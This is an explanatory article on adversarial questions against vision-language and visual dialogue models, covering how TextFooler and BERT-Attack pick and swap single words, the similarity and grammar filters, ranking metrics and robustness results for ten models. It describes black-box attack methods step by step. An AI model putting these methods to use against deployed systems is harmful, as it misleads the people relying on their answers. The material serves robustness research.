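# Adversarial questions and cross-modal consistency in vision-language models

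## Images, questions and dialogue as inputs to one model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces or ranks text answers. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and ask about a picture over several turns of conversation. It is easy to make a model fail on a question it would have answered correctly, either by swapping one word for a near-synonym or by first holding a short exchange that fits the picture. A question with that effect is an adversarial question. Yu and Rieser (2023), in *Adversarial Textual Robustness of Visual Dialog*, point out that worst-case wordings can also arise spontaneously while people use a system, without an attacker.

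In one example, the image is a view through a window onto a street. Asked "Are any of them stores?", a model correctly ranks "Yes" first, but it ranks "No" first when "retailers" replaces "stores". Nothing else in the input changes, and few people would expect the new word to change the answer.

### From pixels and words to one sequence

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model, and some mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. All of these parts work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, an image, or a piece of either. The software splits a sentence into tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and looks up an embedding for each. Many current image encoders cut the picture into small square patches and compute an embedding for each patch.

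According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a learned linear projection then gives the remaining 256 vectors the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model therefore receives the whole image as 256 "visual tokens". Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which might contain an entire distant shop sign, plus whatever the encoder has mixed in from the rest of the scene.

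The simplest way to combine image and text is to put them end to end. In this design, which *LatentLens* (2026) describes as a common one, the input is a single list of vectors:

$$\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{g}_1, \dots, \mathbf{g}_m, \mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_k).$$

The model's context is a sequence of $m + k$ vectors. The first $m$ are the projected image embeddings, and the other $k$ are the embeddings of the text tokens. Concatenating them this way is common, but some designs keep the image vectors outside the context and give the language model extra attention layers to access them.

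Inside the language model, attention layers repeatedly update each vector with information from other vectors in the context. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual restriction, a causal mask, which prevents any position from drawing on later ones. If the image comes first, then the earlier dialogue, then the current question, the words of the question can draw on everything before them, but the vectors for the image cannot draw on the question. Changing "stores" to "retailers" in the question therefore alters only the computation from that word onwards, and the model's representation of the street stays the same. A change to an earlier turn of the dialogue affects more of the computation, because every later position, including the whole question, can draw on it.

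The answer comes out one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the context and repeats, so that the probability of a complete answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid \mathbf{x}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, \mathbf{x}).$$

The first token almost entirely determines the answer to a yes-or-no question. If "Yes" and "No" have similar probabilities, a slight change anywhere in the context can switch which one is more likely.

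Embeddings also serve a second purpose, for attackers and defenders alike: they allow a program to estimate how similar two things are. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An encoder that produces a single embedding for a whole sentence makes it possible to score two wordings of a question in this way. If a model has learned to place images and texts in one space, the same formula scores a picture against a caption. What the number means depends entirely on the encoder's training, which becomes important below.

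### The visual dialogue task

Visual dialogue is the task of answering a question about an image given its caption and the earlier questions and answers. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, introduced it together with the VisDial dataset. At round $t$ the model receives an image $I$, the current question $Q_t$, and a history

$$H = (C, (Q_1, A_1), \dots, (Q_{t-1}, A_{t-1})),$$

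where $C$ is the caption and each pair is an earlier question with its answer. It must then supply $A_t$.

To collect the data, Das and colleagues paired crowd workers in a live chat. One worker saw only the caption and asked questions to imagine the hidden image, while the other saw the image and answered. Each conversation ran for ten rounds. People in such conversations often refer back to what was already said, so the questions are short and often use pronouns. At least one pronoun appears in 38% of the questions and 98% of the dialogues.

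The older systems rank 100 candidate answers rather than writing their own. Das and colleagues used a program to assemble each list from the human's answer, the answers to the 50 most similar questions about other images, the 30 most popular answers in the dataset (such as "yes", "no" and "white"), and enough random answers to reach 100. A discriminative model encodes the whole input as one vector and scores each candidate by its dot product with that vector. A generative model ranks the candidates by the probability it assigns to generating each one.

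These systems also lacked the single shared context described above. In the models from *History for Visual Dialog* (Agarwal, Bui and colleagues, 2020), an object detector supplied 36 image regions as vectors of 2,048 numbers each, separate encoders processed the question and the history, and further layers combined the results. Because the components were separate, researchers could leave out the history or the image and train a model on what remained.

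Today's assistants generate free text. *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (2020) defines that version of the task in the same notation: given $I$ and the dialogue up to the current question, generate the answer. The inputs are the same, but failure is harder to score. With a ranked list, Yu and Rieser can count an attack as successful as soon as the top candidate is no longer the human's answer. Even that rule overcounts, since a list may contain "yes", "yep" and "yeah", and a move from one to another harms nobody. For part of the dataset, crowd workers therefore rated every candidate's relevance between 0 and 1. Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, an earlier version of their paper, explain that these ratings are the relevance scores in the street example:

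| Rank | "Are any of them stores?" | Relevance | "Are any of them retailers?" | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes. | 0.8 | No. | 0 |
| 2 | No. | 0 | Yes. | 0.8 |
| 3 | I think so. | 0.2 | I can not tell. | 0.2 |
| 4 | I can not tell. | 0.2 | Not that I can see. | 0.2 |

The reversal is a real error rather than a quirk of phrasing, because "No" has a relevance of zero. However, the correct answer fell by only one place.

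The question "Are any of them stores?" cannot be answered on its own because "them" has no referent. The caption, "We are looking out a window onto a street scene", contains no plural noun it could refer to, and the first two exchanges establish only that the picture is in colour and shows the outdoors. Yu and Rieser's figure omits the turn that establishes what "them" refers to, though buildings are the obvious guess.

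A person who could see the photograph would probably make that guess and be right, which suggests that the dialogue history often adds little. Agarwal and colleagues showed crowd workers an image and a question without the preceding dialogue, and kept the 885 cases on which at least two of three workers agreed. In 67% of these, the workers said they could answer confidently from the image alone. Only 11% needed the dialogue, as "About how many?" does when earlier turns have been about skiers. A pronoun in a question is therefore a poor sign that the history is indispensable. Das and colleagues also found that the history helped less when people could see the image. Their subjects ranked ten candidate answers, and put the original human answer first 25% of the time with the question alone, 30% with the history added, 46% with the image added and 48% with both.

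### What counts as an adversarial question

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has modified, often only minimally, so that a model misclassifies them while people still recognise the original class. The idea comes from work on images, where an attacker can shift thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sentences are never indistinguishable, so a definition for text has to say which visible changes are acceptable. Their definition starts with a model $F$ and an input $x$ that it classifies correctly. A changed input $x_{adv}$ is a successful adversarial example if it achieves the attacker's goal (here, any wrong answer) and satisfies every constraint $C_1, \dots, C_n$ that compares it with $x$.

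How the attacker finds $x_{adv}$ depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internals to calculate which change would do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the outputs, and must try variants and see how the outputs change. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. It also recognises intermediate "gray-box" cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Yu and Rieser work in the black-box setting, but their attacker sees how the prediction changes after each trial, which is more information than a chat window showing one finished sentence would give.

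An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. NIST warns that the field has a history of defences that withstood weak attackers in their developers' own tests but were later broken by stronger ones.

Yu and Rieser adopt three constraints on the changed sentence. Let $X$ be the original sentence, $X_{adv}$ the changed one and $Y$ the correct answer, with $F(X) = Y$ and $F(X_{adv}) \neq Y$. The first constraint is that the two sentences have similar meanings, so that $\mathrm{Sim}(X, X_{adv}) \geq \varepsilon$, where $\mathrm{Sim}$ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold the experimenter chooses. The second is that $X_{adv}$ is fluent and grammatical. The third, label consistency, is that people still give the answer $Y$ after the change. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the word-replacement program TextFooler,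 had already set out much the same constraints for attacks on text classifiers.

An edit can meet some of the conditions but not others. Morris and colleagues give the example of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and the grammar but changes the correct label.

A program can enforce the first condition automatically, but this is also where it most often fails. Yu and Rieser use the Universal Sentence Encoder, which reaches a correlation of 0.782 on a standard benchmark of sentence similarity, according to Morris and colleagues. That is respectable but still allows glaring errors. TextFooler, which applies a similarity threshold with the same encoder, changed a film review's praise for a "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues raised the thresholds to match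 human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strictly the attacker enforced the conditions.

Images add a difficulty that no threshold can remove, because $\mathrm{Sim}$ compares only the two sentences, while the correct answer also depends on the image. If the street has ordinary shopfronts, "stores" and "retailers" refer to the same buildings and the answer is yes either way. If one of the buildings is the head office of a supermarket chain, its occupant is a retailer but the building is not a store. If "them" refers to people behind market stalls, they may well be retailers but cannot be stores. "Outlets" is another near-synonym for "stores", but in a photograph of a kitchen wall it would mean sockets. The similarity score for a given pair of sentences is the same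 whatever the image shows. Judging whether the replacement is fair requires seeing the image and knowing what "them" refers to.

Label consistency also differs from whether an alteration goes unnoticed, although Yu and Rieser describe the two together. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) separates them. It calls an example valid if people classify it correctly, and natural to the degree that people do not suspect an alteration. A reader might find "retailers" a stiff word for a casual chat about a photograph and still answer yes.

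### Two senses of consistency

In research on these attacks, "consistent" can describe two different properties, one of which helps the attacker. A question can be consistent with its context, meaning that it mentions things in the image and its pronouns have something to refer to. "Are any of them retailers?" meets both conditions. A replacement that suits a street scene looks like an ordinary follow-up, so the context that should determine the answer also makes the attack harder to notice.

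The other property is agreement between modalities, meaning that the question, dialogue or answer is consistent with the image. A defender can test for this, but the test has to include the answer. In the street example, the image shows shops and the answer is "No", so comparing only the question with the image would reveal no conflict. The defender could, for instance, compare the answer with a separate description of the image or with the answer to the original wording.

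van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, measured one form of agreement directly. They posed each question as text, as an image of the same text, and as a mixture of the two, and recorded how often a model $f$ gave the same answer $N$ questions long:

$$\mathrm{RER} = \frac{|\{q : f(q_{\text{text}}) = f(q_{\text{image}}) = f(q_{\text{mixed}})\}|}{N}.$$

This rate appeals to defenders because they can compute it without the correct answers, which they don't have. Across the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the rate ranged from 6.6% to 90.7%, counting only questions whose rendered text the model had transcribed correctly. Models with higher rates also tended to show a larger gap in cosine similarity between matching and non-matching pairs of text and image.

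Even the best of these models gave different answers to about 9% of questions with no attacker present, so a defence that treated every disagreement as an attack would raise many false alarms. Checking consistency is also harder in visual dialogue than in this test, because a photograph, unlike a rendered sentence, has no exact equivalent in text, and any description used in its place may contain mistakes.

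A model's answers can also agree across modalities and still be wrong. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three models the same multiple-choice items as audio and as images, and counted a disagreement whenever the two choices differed. They then altered the models' internal vectors along the directions that carry the answer. Altering them for one modality produced disagreement between the two. When Cho and Park made the same alteration for both, the answers could change and still largely agree with each other. They intervened inside the network rather than rewording the questions, but comparing the two answers would also fail to detect an attack that pushed both modalities to the same wrong answer.

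## Changing one word of a question

Because finding replacements like "retailers" by hand would be slow, Yu and Rieser used two attack programs that other researchers had written for text classifiers, TextFooler and BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), to attack visual dialogue models. Both programs find the word that matters most to the model's answer, list possible replacements, discard the unsuitable ones, and try the rest until the model's top answer changes. They differ mainly in how they draw up the list.

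### Finding the word to change

The program first measures how much the model's answer depends on each word. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the score that the model gives the correct answer $Y$ for the question $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the same question without the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}),$$

so a word ranks high if the correct answer loses a lot of its score when the word disappears. Sometimes the deletion alone is enough to switch the prediction to a wrong answer $\bar{Y}$. In that case TextFooler also adds the amount that the wrong answer gained, $F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)$. Li and colleagues put a placeholder where the word was instead of deleting it, but the subtraction is the same. Besides the model's scores, the attacker has to know the correct answer in advance.

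The program then skips stop words, which are common function words such as "is", "the" and "of". Yu and Rieser adapted the usual list to conversations about pictures. Compared with the TextFooler list in TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, theirs adds "do", "see", "look" and "some" and omits "first", "same", "one" and "empty". In "Are any of them stores?", four of the five words are on their list, so the program can change only "stores", regardless of the importance scores.

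The attack is stronger when it can also change the words on the stop-word list. Yu and Rieser ran most of their detailed tests with BERT-Attack on MCA-I-H, a model that takes the image and the dialogue history as input. Before any attack, this model ranked the human's answer first for 50.0% of questions. That figure fell to 45.2% when the program left stop words unchanged and to 43.7% when it could change any word. Yu and Rieser kept the list because replacing question words, prepositions and pronouns made the sentences highly ungrammatical. Such replacements can also change what the question asks. For example, "Are all of them stores?" is grammatical, but the correct answer for a street with one shop and five houses is no.

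### Where the substitutes come from

TextFooler looks up replacements in a fixed table with one embedding per word. The embeddings are "counter-fitted", meaning that their makers adjusted them after ordinary training to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart. For each target word, TextFooler takes up to 50 words with the highest cosine similarity above a minimum. *Is BERT Really Robust?* gives the minimum as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the released code uses 0.5. Because the table is fixed, the candidates for "flat" are the same in every sentence.

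BERT-Attack makes a new list of replacement words for every sentence. It uses BERT, a masked language model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Li and colleagues give BERT the full sentence with nothing hidden, because if "cat" is missing from "I like the cat", then "dog" fits the gap just as well. Leaving "cat" visible keeps the predictions closer to the original meaning. One pass through BERT gives the $K$ most probable tokens at every position. Where BERT's vocabulary splits a rare word into $t$ pieces, the program forms all $K^t$ combinations of predicted pieces and keeps the ones that BERT scores as the most plausible text.

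Yu and Rieser give examples of what goes wrong when a replacement word is chosen without using the rest of the sentence. TextFooler changed "Is it a flat screen?" to "Is it a loft screen?" because a single embedding represents "flat" both as an apartment, which a loft can also be, and as a description of a television. They list no successful replacement from BERT-Attack for this question. In "Is it a close up of their faces or their bodies?", TextFooler replaced "faces" with "confront", which is a synonym only if "faces" is a verb. BERT-Attack replaced it with "face", which is clumsy but easy to understand. The two methods' replacements are closer in quality on simpler questions. In a question about the colour of a house, TextFooler replaced "house" with "residence" and BERT-Attack replaced it with "home".

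A part-of-speech filter should have rejected "confront". Yu and Rieser attribute the failure to the software that labels nouns and verbs. TextFooler's own rule may also be a cause, since according to TextAttack it is designed to let nouns and verbs replace each other.

An attack counts as successful if the model's answer changes, even if the altered question is nonsensical. TextFooler reduced MCA-I-H's share of correct top answers by 13.8% in relative terms and BERT-Attack reduced it by 9.6%, but TextFooler needed about 20 queries to the model per question and BERT-Attack about five. Some of TextFooler's lead probably comes from questions like the one about the loft screen. Similarly, TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, but the older search method did slightly better when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, although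 it used far more queries.

BERT uses the rest of the sentence to suggest replacements, but few of them are synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took news items that TextFooler had attacked, generated 30 candidates for each changed word, and checked them against WordNet, a database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. On average, the counter-fitted embeddings supplied 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. BERT, with the word left visible, supplied 0.14 and 0.58. With either method, 27 or 28 of the 30 candidates were neither synonyms nor antonyms nor other forms of the same word. WordNet is a strict standard, and some of these candidates may be usable in context. Still, most are unsuitable, so the quality of the final question depends heavily on the filters.

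Neither program uses the image directly, so the image affects the attack only through the attacked model's scores. BERT can use the word "screen" to rule out apartments, but nothing in "Is the fireplace lit?" counts against "furnace". BERT-Attack did make that substitution, which looks odd beside a picture of a living room. Other attacks choose their substitutes from the image.

### Filtering and trying the candidates

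The program removes candidates whose part of speech differs from the original's, and then removes antonyms. BERT-Attack needs the antonym filter because opposites tend to fit the same gap in a sentence. Li and colleagues applied it only to sentiment classification, where swapping "good" for "bad" reverses the correct label. An antonym can also reverse the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and the filter misses some antonyms. When Yu and Rieser ran the attack without a similarity threshold, one change counted as a success was from "Are they indoors?" to "Are they outdoors?", where a model should change its answer.

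The program then inserts each remaining candidate into the question and keeps it only if the embeddings of the old and new versions have a similarity of at least $\varepsilon$. Yu and Rieser use $\varepsilon = 0.5$ by default and describe this threshold as a plain cosine, which would allow an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two embeddings. TextFooler's code also uses 0.5, but its threshold is much stricter. TextAttack's developers noticed that the code omits a division by $\pi$, so 0.5 limits the angle to half a radian (about 29 degrees), which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88.

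The similarity score may also be unreliable for such short texts. *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that the score becomes more stable above ten words, but the average question in visual dialogue has only 6.2 words. TextAttack's version of TextFooler skips the similarity check for texts shorter than 15 words, so if it were applied unchanged to visual dialogue, it would check almost none of the questions.

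Sentence similarity is also unreliable for longer texts. When Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items with antonyms, the similarity was about as high as when they used synonyms. With random common words, it generally stayed above 0.80. They also tested LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Yu and Rieser add as an optional last filter. They took 1,039 sentences in which the tool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to a wrong form. The tool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

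Both programs then query the model with the candidates that pass the filters. TextFooler tries all the candidates for a word and, if several change the answer, picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. BERT-Attack stops at the first candidate that changes the answer. If no candidate does, both programs keep the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer and move on to the next word in the ranking.

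### One question from start to finish

In one of Yu and Rieser's examples, MCA-I-H correctly ranked "No" first for the question "Is the mannequin a woman?". After BERT-Attack changed a single word, the model ranked "Yes" first. The question, the final replacement and the two answers below are real. The scores and rejected candidates are invented to show the steps.

Suppose that the model gives "No" a score of 0.50 and "Yes" 0.40. Without "mannequin", the score for "No" falls to 0.47, so the importance of that word is 0.03. Without "woman" it falls to 0.41, an importance of 0.09. "Is", "the" and "a" are stop words, so whatever they score, the program ignores them. It starts with "woman", and BERT proposes five replacements:

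| Candidate | Similarity to the original question | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real | – | – | – | Wrong part of speech |
| man | – | – | – | Antonym |
| doll | 0.44 | – | – | Below $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
| lady | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.43 | Top answer is still "No" |
| girl | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Top answer is now "Yes" |

The program tries "lady" first because it has the higher similarity, but this only narrows the gap. "Girl" then makes "Yes" the top answer, and the attack ends without changing "mannequin". "Is the mannequin a girl?" is grammatical, so a grammar checker would have no reason to flag it.

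The program can record a success even when the model has not made a mistake, because it compares the new answer with the stored answer to the old question. If the mannequin is a man in a suit, "No" is the correct answer to both questions and the attack has worked as intended. If it is a child-sized figure in a school dress, "No" was right for "woman" but "Yes" is right for "girl", and the program still records a success. Yu and Rieser therefore also had people judge the altered questions.

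### Why short questions are hard targets

Questions average 6.2 words, so changing one word alters about a sixth of the text. Often there is no second word for the attacker to change. For example, "Is it sunny?", "What color?" and "How many?" each have only one word that isn't on the stop list.

An attack can accumulate more small effects in a longer text. On film reviews averaging 215 words, Li and colleagues changed 4.4% of the words, or about nine per review, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 11.4%. On MCA-I-H, Yu and Rieser's version of the same program lowered the share of correct top answers only from 50.0% to 45.2%. The two tasks differ in other ways, and the image and the dialogue may give the model some protection. But a program that changes one or two words would be expected to fail more often than one that changes nine. Li and colleagues also warned that substitutes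 chosen from context make less sense in extremely short texts, which have hardly any context.

The shortage of words also makes the importance ranking less useful. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, TextFooler attacked film reviews of about 20 words and changed roughly three words in each. Choosing those words by importance cut the classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while choosing the same number at random cut it only to 68.3%. Yu and Rieser repeated the comparison on MCA-I-H and found a much smaller difference, with a relative drop of 9.6% using the ranking and 7.6% using random words. With one or two words available, a random choice will often pick the same word as the ranking.

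### What stricter filters cost the attacker

Yu and Rieser ran BERT-Attack on MCA-I-H at four values of $\varepsilon$ and counted the successful attacks out of 2,064. The examples show what each setting allows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Successful attacks | Relative drop in correct top answers | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 219 (10.6%) | 10.8% | "Are they titled?" to "Are they untitled?" |
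| 0.3 | 215 (10.4%) | 10.8% | "What is the adult doing?" to "What is the adult done?" |
| 0.5 | 198 (9.6%) | 9.6% | "Is her hair pulled back?" to "Is her wig pulled back?" |
| 0.7 | 135 (6.5%) | 6.0% | "Is it a large church?" to "Is it a big church?" |

Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.5 removes 21 successes, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 removes another 63. This fits the average similarity of the altered questions, which was already about 0.71 at the loosest setting, so few fell below the lower thresholds. The examples suggest that the default of 0.5 is too lenient. It excludes opposites like "untitled", but it admits "wig", which presupposes something about the woman that the original question did not.

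The two columns of percentages must measure different things, though they look alike. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the share of correct top answers fell by 4.8 percentage points, which would be about 99 of 2,064 questions, half the number of successes in the table. Comparing settings within one column is therefore safer than comparing the two columns. The trade-off also differs between measures. Mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the human's answer in the list, fell slightly more at the strictest threshold (15.2%) than at the loosest (14.1%).

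Adding the filters one at a time gave similar results. The attack succeeded 224 times with none of these three quality filters, 221 times with the part-of-speech filter, 198 times after the similarity threshold $\varepsilon = 0.5$ was added, and 190 times after the grammar checker was added. The similarity threshold accounts for 23 of the 34 lost successes. The grammar checker removed only eight, but without it the program could produce ungrammatical questions such as "Does the snow appears fresh?".

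An attacker who wants better questions therefore gives up about 15% of the successes, which seems a small loss. In Morris and colleagues' experiments on text classifiers, by contrast, filters that matched human judgement eliminated most of the successful attacks. The difference may be due more to the filters than to the models. Morris and colleagues needed a sentence similarity of 0.98 before people generally agreed that the meaning was preserved, while Yu and Rieser's strictest setting was 0.7. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since changing one word moves the embedding of a six-word question further than that of a long review. But Morris and colleagues also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old word and the new one, and this filter stopped more attacks than any other. When they removed it, the success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%.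 Yu and Rieser's filters for BERT-Attack include no such word-level test, so it is unknown how many of the 190 remaining attacks would pass one.

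## What the image and dialogue history add to robustness

When an attacker changes a word in the question, the image and dialogue history stay the same, so a model that uses them might still answer correctly. To measure how much protection they give, Yu and Rieser attacked ten visual dialogue models that differ in which of these inputs they receive and how they combine them. The models date from about 2019 to 2021 and rank candidate answers, an older approach, so the figures don't describe current systems.

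### Scoring a ranked list of answers

A ranking task needs several scores because more than one candidate answer can be right, for example "yes" and "yep". The candidate lists that Das and colleagues built include both "grey" and "gray".

Recall at $k$ is the share of questions for which the human's answer is among the model's top $k$ candidates, so recall at 1 counts only the questions where that answer ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank also gives partial credit for lower ranks, such as 0.5 for second place.

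Both measures treat the human's answer as the only correct one. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) uses the crowd workers' relevance ratings instead. If $K$ candidates have a relevance above zero, and $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the candidate in position $i$, then

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{best}}},$$

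where $\mathrm{DCG}_{\text{best}}$ is the value for the best possible order. A relevant answer counts for less the further down it comes.

Suppose that the question is "Is it sunny?", the human answered "Yes", and the list has only five candidates. "Yes" and "Yep" have a relevance of 1, "I think so" has 0.4, and "No" and "White" have 0. This invented table scores the original ranking and three that an attack might produce:

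| Ranking | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yep, I think so, No, White | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yep, Yes, I think so, No, White | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No, Yes, Yep, I think so, White | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| No, White, Yep, I think so, Yes | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.27 |

With "No" first and "Yes" second, the DCG is $0 + 1/\log_2 3 + 1/\log_2 4 \approx 1.13$. The best order gives 1.83, so NDCG is 0.62. Only NDCG distinguishes this error from the harmless ranking that starts with "Yep".

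The same thing happens with real questions. In one of Yu and Rieser's examples, changing "pets" to "animals" in "Are there any pets in the photo?" changed the top answer from "No pets or people" to "No". That counts as a successful attack, although both answers may be true. In another, changing "color" to "colour" in a question about a plane changed the answer from "White" to "Not sure", which is a worse answer. *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue* (Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme case. For "Does she have long hair?", the paper's method ranked the recorded answer "No" 41st, below "No, it is short hair", "Short" and "No it's short".

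NDCG has its own weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues found that raters had given the human's own answer a relevance of zero for 186 of the 2,064 rated validation questions, and that the measure rewards safe replies such as "I can't tell". After they trained MCA-I-H further on the relevance ratings, its NDCG rose from 60.3 to 72.2, while its recall at 1 fell from 51.1% to 26.9%.

Yu and Rieser report the effect of an attack as a relative drop, which is the fall in score divided by the score before the attack. A fall from 50% to 45% is a relative drop of 10%. They also count the queries per question, because an attack that needs more queries takes more resources and is more likely to be discovered.

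### Ten models under attack

Agarwal and colleagues built five of the ten models from the same components, modular co-attention (MCA) networks, in which the question determines how much weight each image region or earlier turn receives. MCA-I uses the question and the image, and MCA-H uses the question and the history. MCA-I-H processes the image and the history in two separate streams and joins the results at the end. MCA-I-HGQ first uses the history to enrich the question, so that pronouns such as "it" and "they" have a referent, and then applies the enriched question to the image. MCA-I-VGH first links the history to image regions.

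Of the other five models, recursive visual attention (RvA) goes back through the dialogue to work out which part of the image a question is about. P1 and P1+P2 are based on *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (Qi, Niu and colleagues, 2019). The first principle (P1) removes the direct route from the history to the answer, and the second (P2) corrects for the preferences of the people who wrote and rated the answers. SLG represents the dialogue as a sparse graph, and SLG+KT adds knowledge transferred from another trained model.

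The table gives recall at 1 in percent, with the relative drop in brackets. The last column gives the relative drop in NDCG, first for BERT-Attack and then for TextFooler.

| Model | Input besides the question | Before | After BERT-Attack (5.2 queries) | After TextFooler (19.7–20.1 queries) | Drop in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCA-I | Image | 46.6 | 38.2 (18.0%) | 36.1 (22.5%) | 10.7% / 12.4% |
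| MCA-H | History | 45.9 | 40.0 (12.9%) | 39.1 (14.8%) | 7.3% / 8.0% |
| MCA-I-H | Both | 50.0 | 45.2 (9.6%) | 43.1 (13.8%) | 8.4% / 9.9% |
| MCA-I-HGQ | Both | 50.8 | 45.6 (10.2%) | 44.2 (13.0%) | 8.0% / 9.3% |
| MCA-I-VGH | Both | 48.6 | 43.3 (10.9%) | 41.5 (14.6%) | 8.5% / 9.7% |
| RvA | Both | 49.9 | 43.9 (12.0%) | 43.6 (12.6%) | 9.6% / 10.8% |
| P1 | Image, according to Yu and Rieser | 48.8 | 43.5 (10.9%) | 42.6 (12.7%) | 9.7% / 10.8% |
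| P1+P2 | Both | 41.9 | 37.1 (11.5%) | 35.8 (14.6%) | 7.5% / 8.9% |
| SLG | Both | 49.1 | 43.9 (10.6%) | 43.1 (12.2%) | 7.9% / 8.8% |
| SLG+KT | Both | 48.7 | 42.6 (12.5%) | 41.6 (14.6%) | 8.5% / 9.3% |

Yu and Rieser conclude that models with dialogue history are more robust, and the MCA models' results on recall at 1 support this. Under BERT-Attack, adding the history to a model that has the image cuts the relative drop by nearly half, from 18.0% to 9.6%. Adding the image to a model that has the history cuts it by about a quarter, from 12.9% to 9.6%. Under TextFooler, the history again greatly reduces the drop, but the image reduces it by only one percentage point.

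They also call MCA-I-H the least vulnerable model, but this is true only of recall at 1 under BERT-Attack. SLG, RvA, P1 and MCA-I-HGQ all lose less than MCA-I-H under TextFooler. Under BERT-Attack, it loses 14.6% on recall at 5, more than any other model except MCA-I and SLG+KT.

Much of this ordering could be due to chance. If the figures come from the 2,064 validation questions, MCA-I-H lost about 99 correct top answers. Sampling error could move that number by nearly 20 in either direction, putting the relative drop between about 8% and 11%. Four of the other models are inside that range. MCA-I, at 18.0%, is far outside it, so its larger drop is probably not due to chance.

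A poor model can also have a small relative drop. MCA-H loses the least NDCG under both attacks, and Yu and Rieser suggest that the history helps it find an answer with a similar meaning. But it starts at only 52.2, while MCA-I-H still scores 54.6 after BERT-Attack. MCA-I starts at 61.5 and ends at 54.9. So under attack, the model that Yu and Rieser find least robust still ranks acceptable answers about as well as the one they find most robust. Someone choosing between the two would care about the score under attack as much as about the drop.

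### Attacks on the history

Yu and Rieser then applied the same procedure to the history instead of the question, changing words in the caption, earlier questions or earlier answers. The top answer hardly ever changed, so they counted an attack as successful when it lowered the probability of the correct answer, and measured how much less certain the model became.

Their measure is perplexity. In its usual form, a model that assigns probability $p_i$ to candidate $i$ has a perplexity of

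$$2^{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i},$$

which is 1 when a single candidate has all the probability and 100 when all 100 candidates are equally likely. The formula in Yu and Rieser's paper has no exponent, so it is not entirely clear what they computed. Their values range from 49 to 77, which would make sense as numbers of equally likely candidates. The changes are easier to interpret than the levels.

The perplexity of MCA-H rose from 53.2 to 60.0, the largest increase of any model, plausibly because it has no image to make up for a damaged caption. With both the image and the history as input, MCA-I-H rose from 49.5 to 51.9, MCA-I-HGQ from 49.4 to 52.2 and RvA from 53.4 to 56.4. The increases for SLG and SLG+KT were below one point. MCA-I-VGH and P1+P2 showed no change. Yu and Rieser attribute the MCA-I-VGH result to its encoder, which uses only one round of the history.

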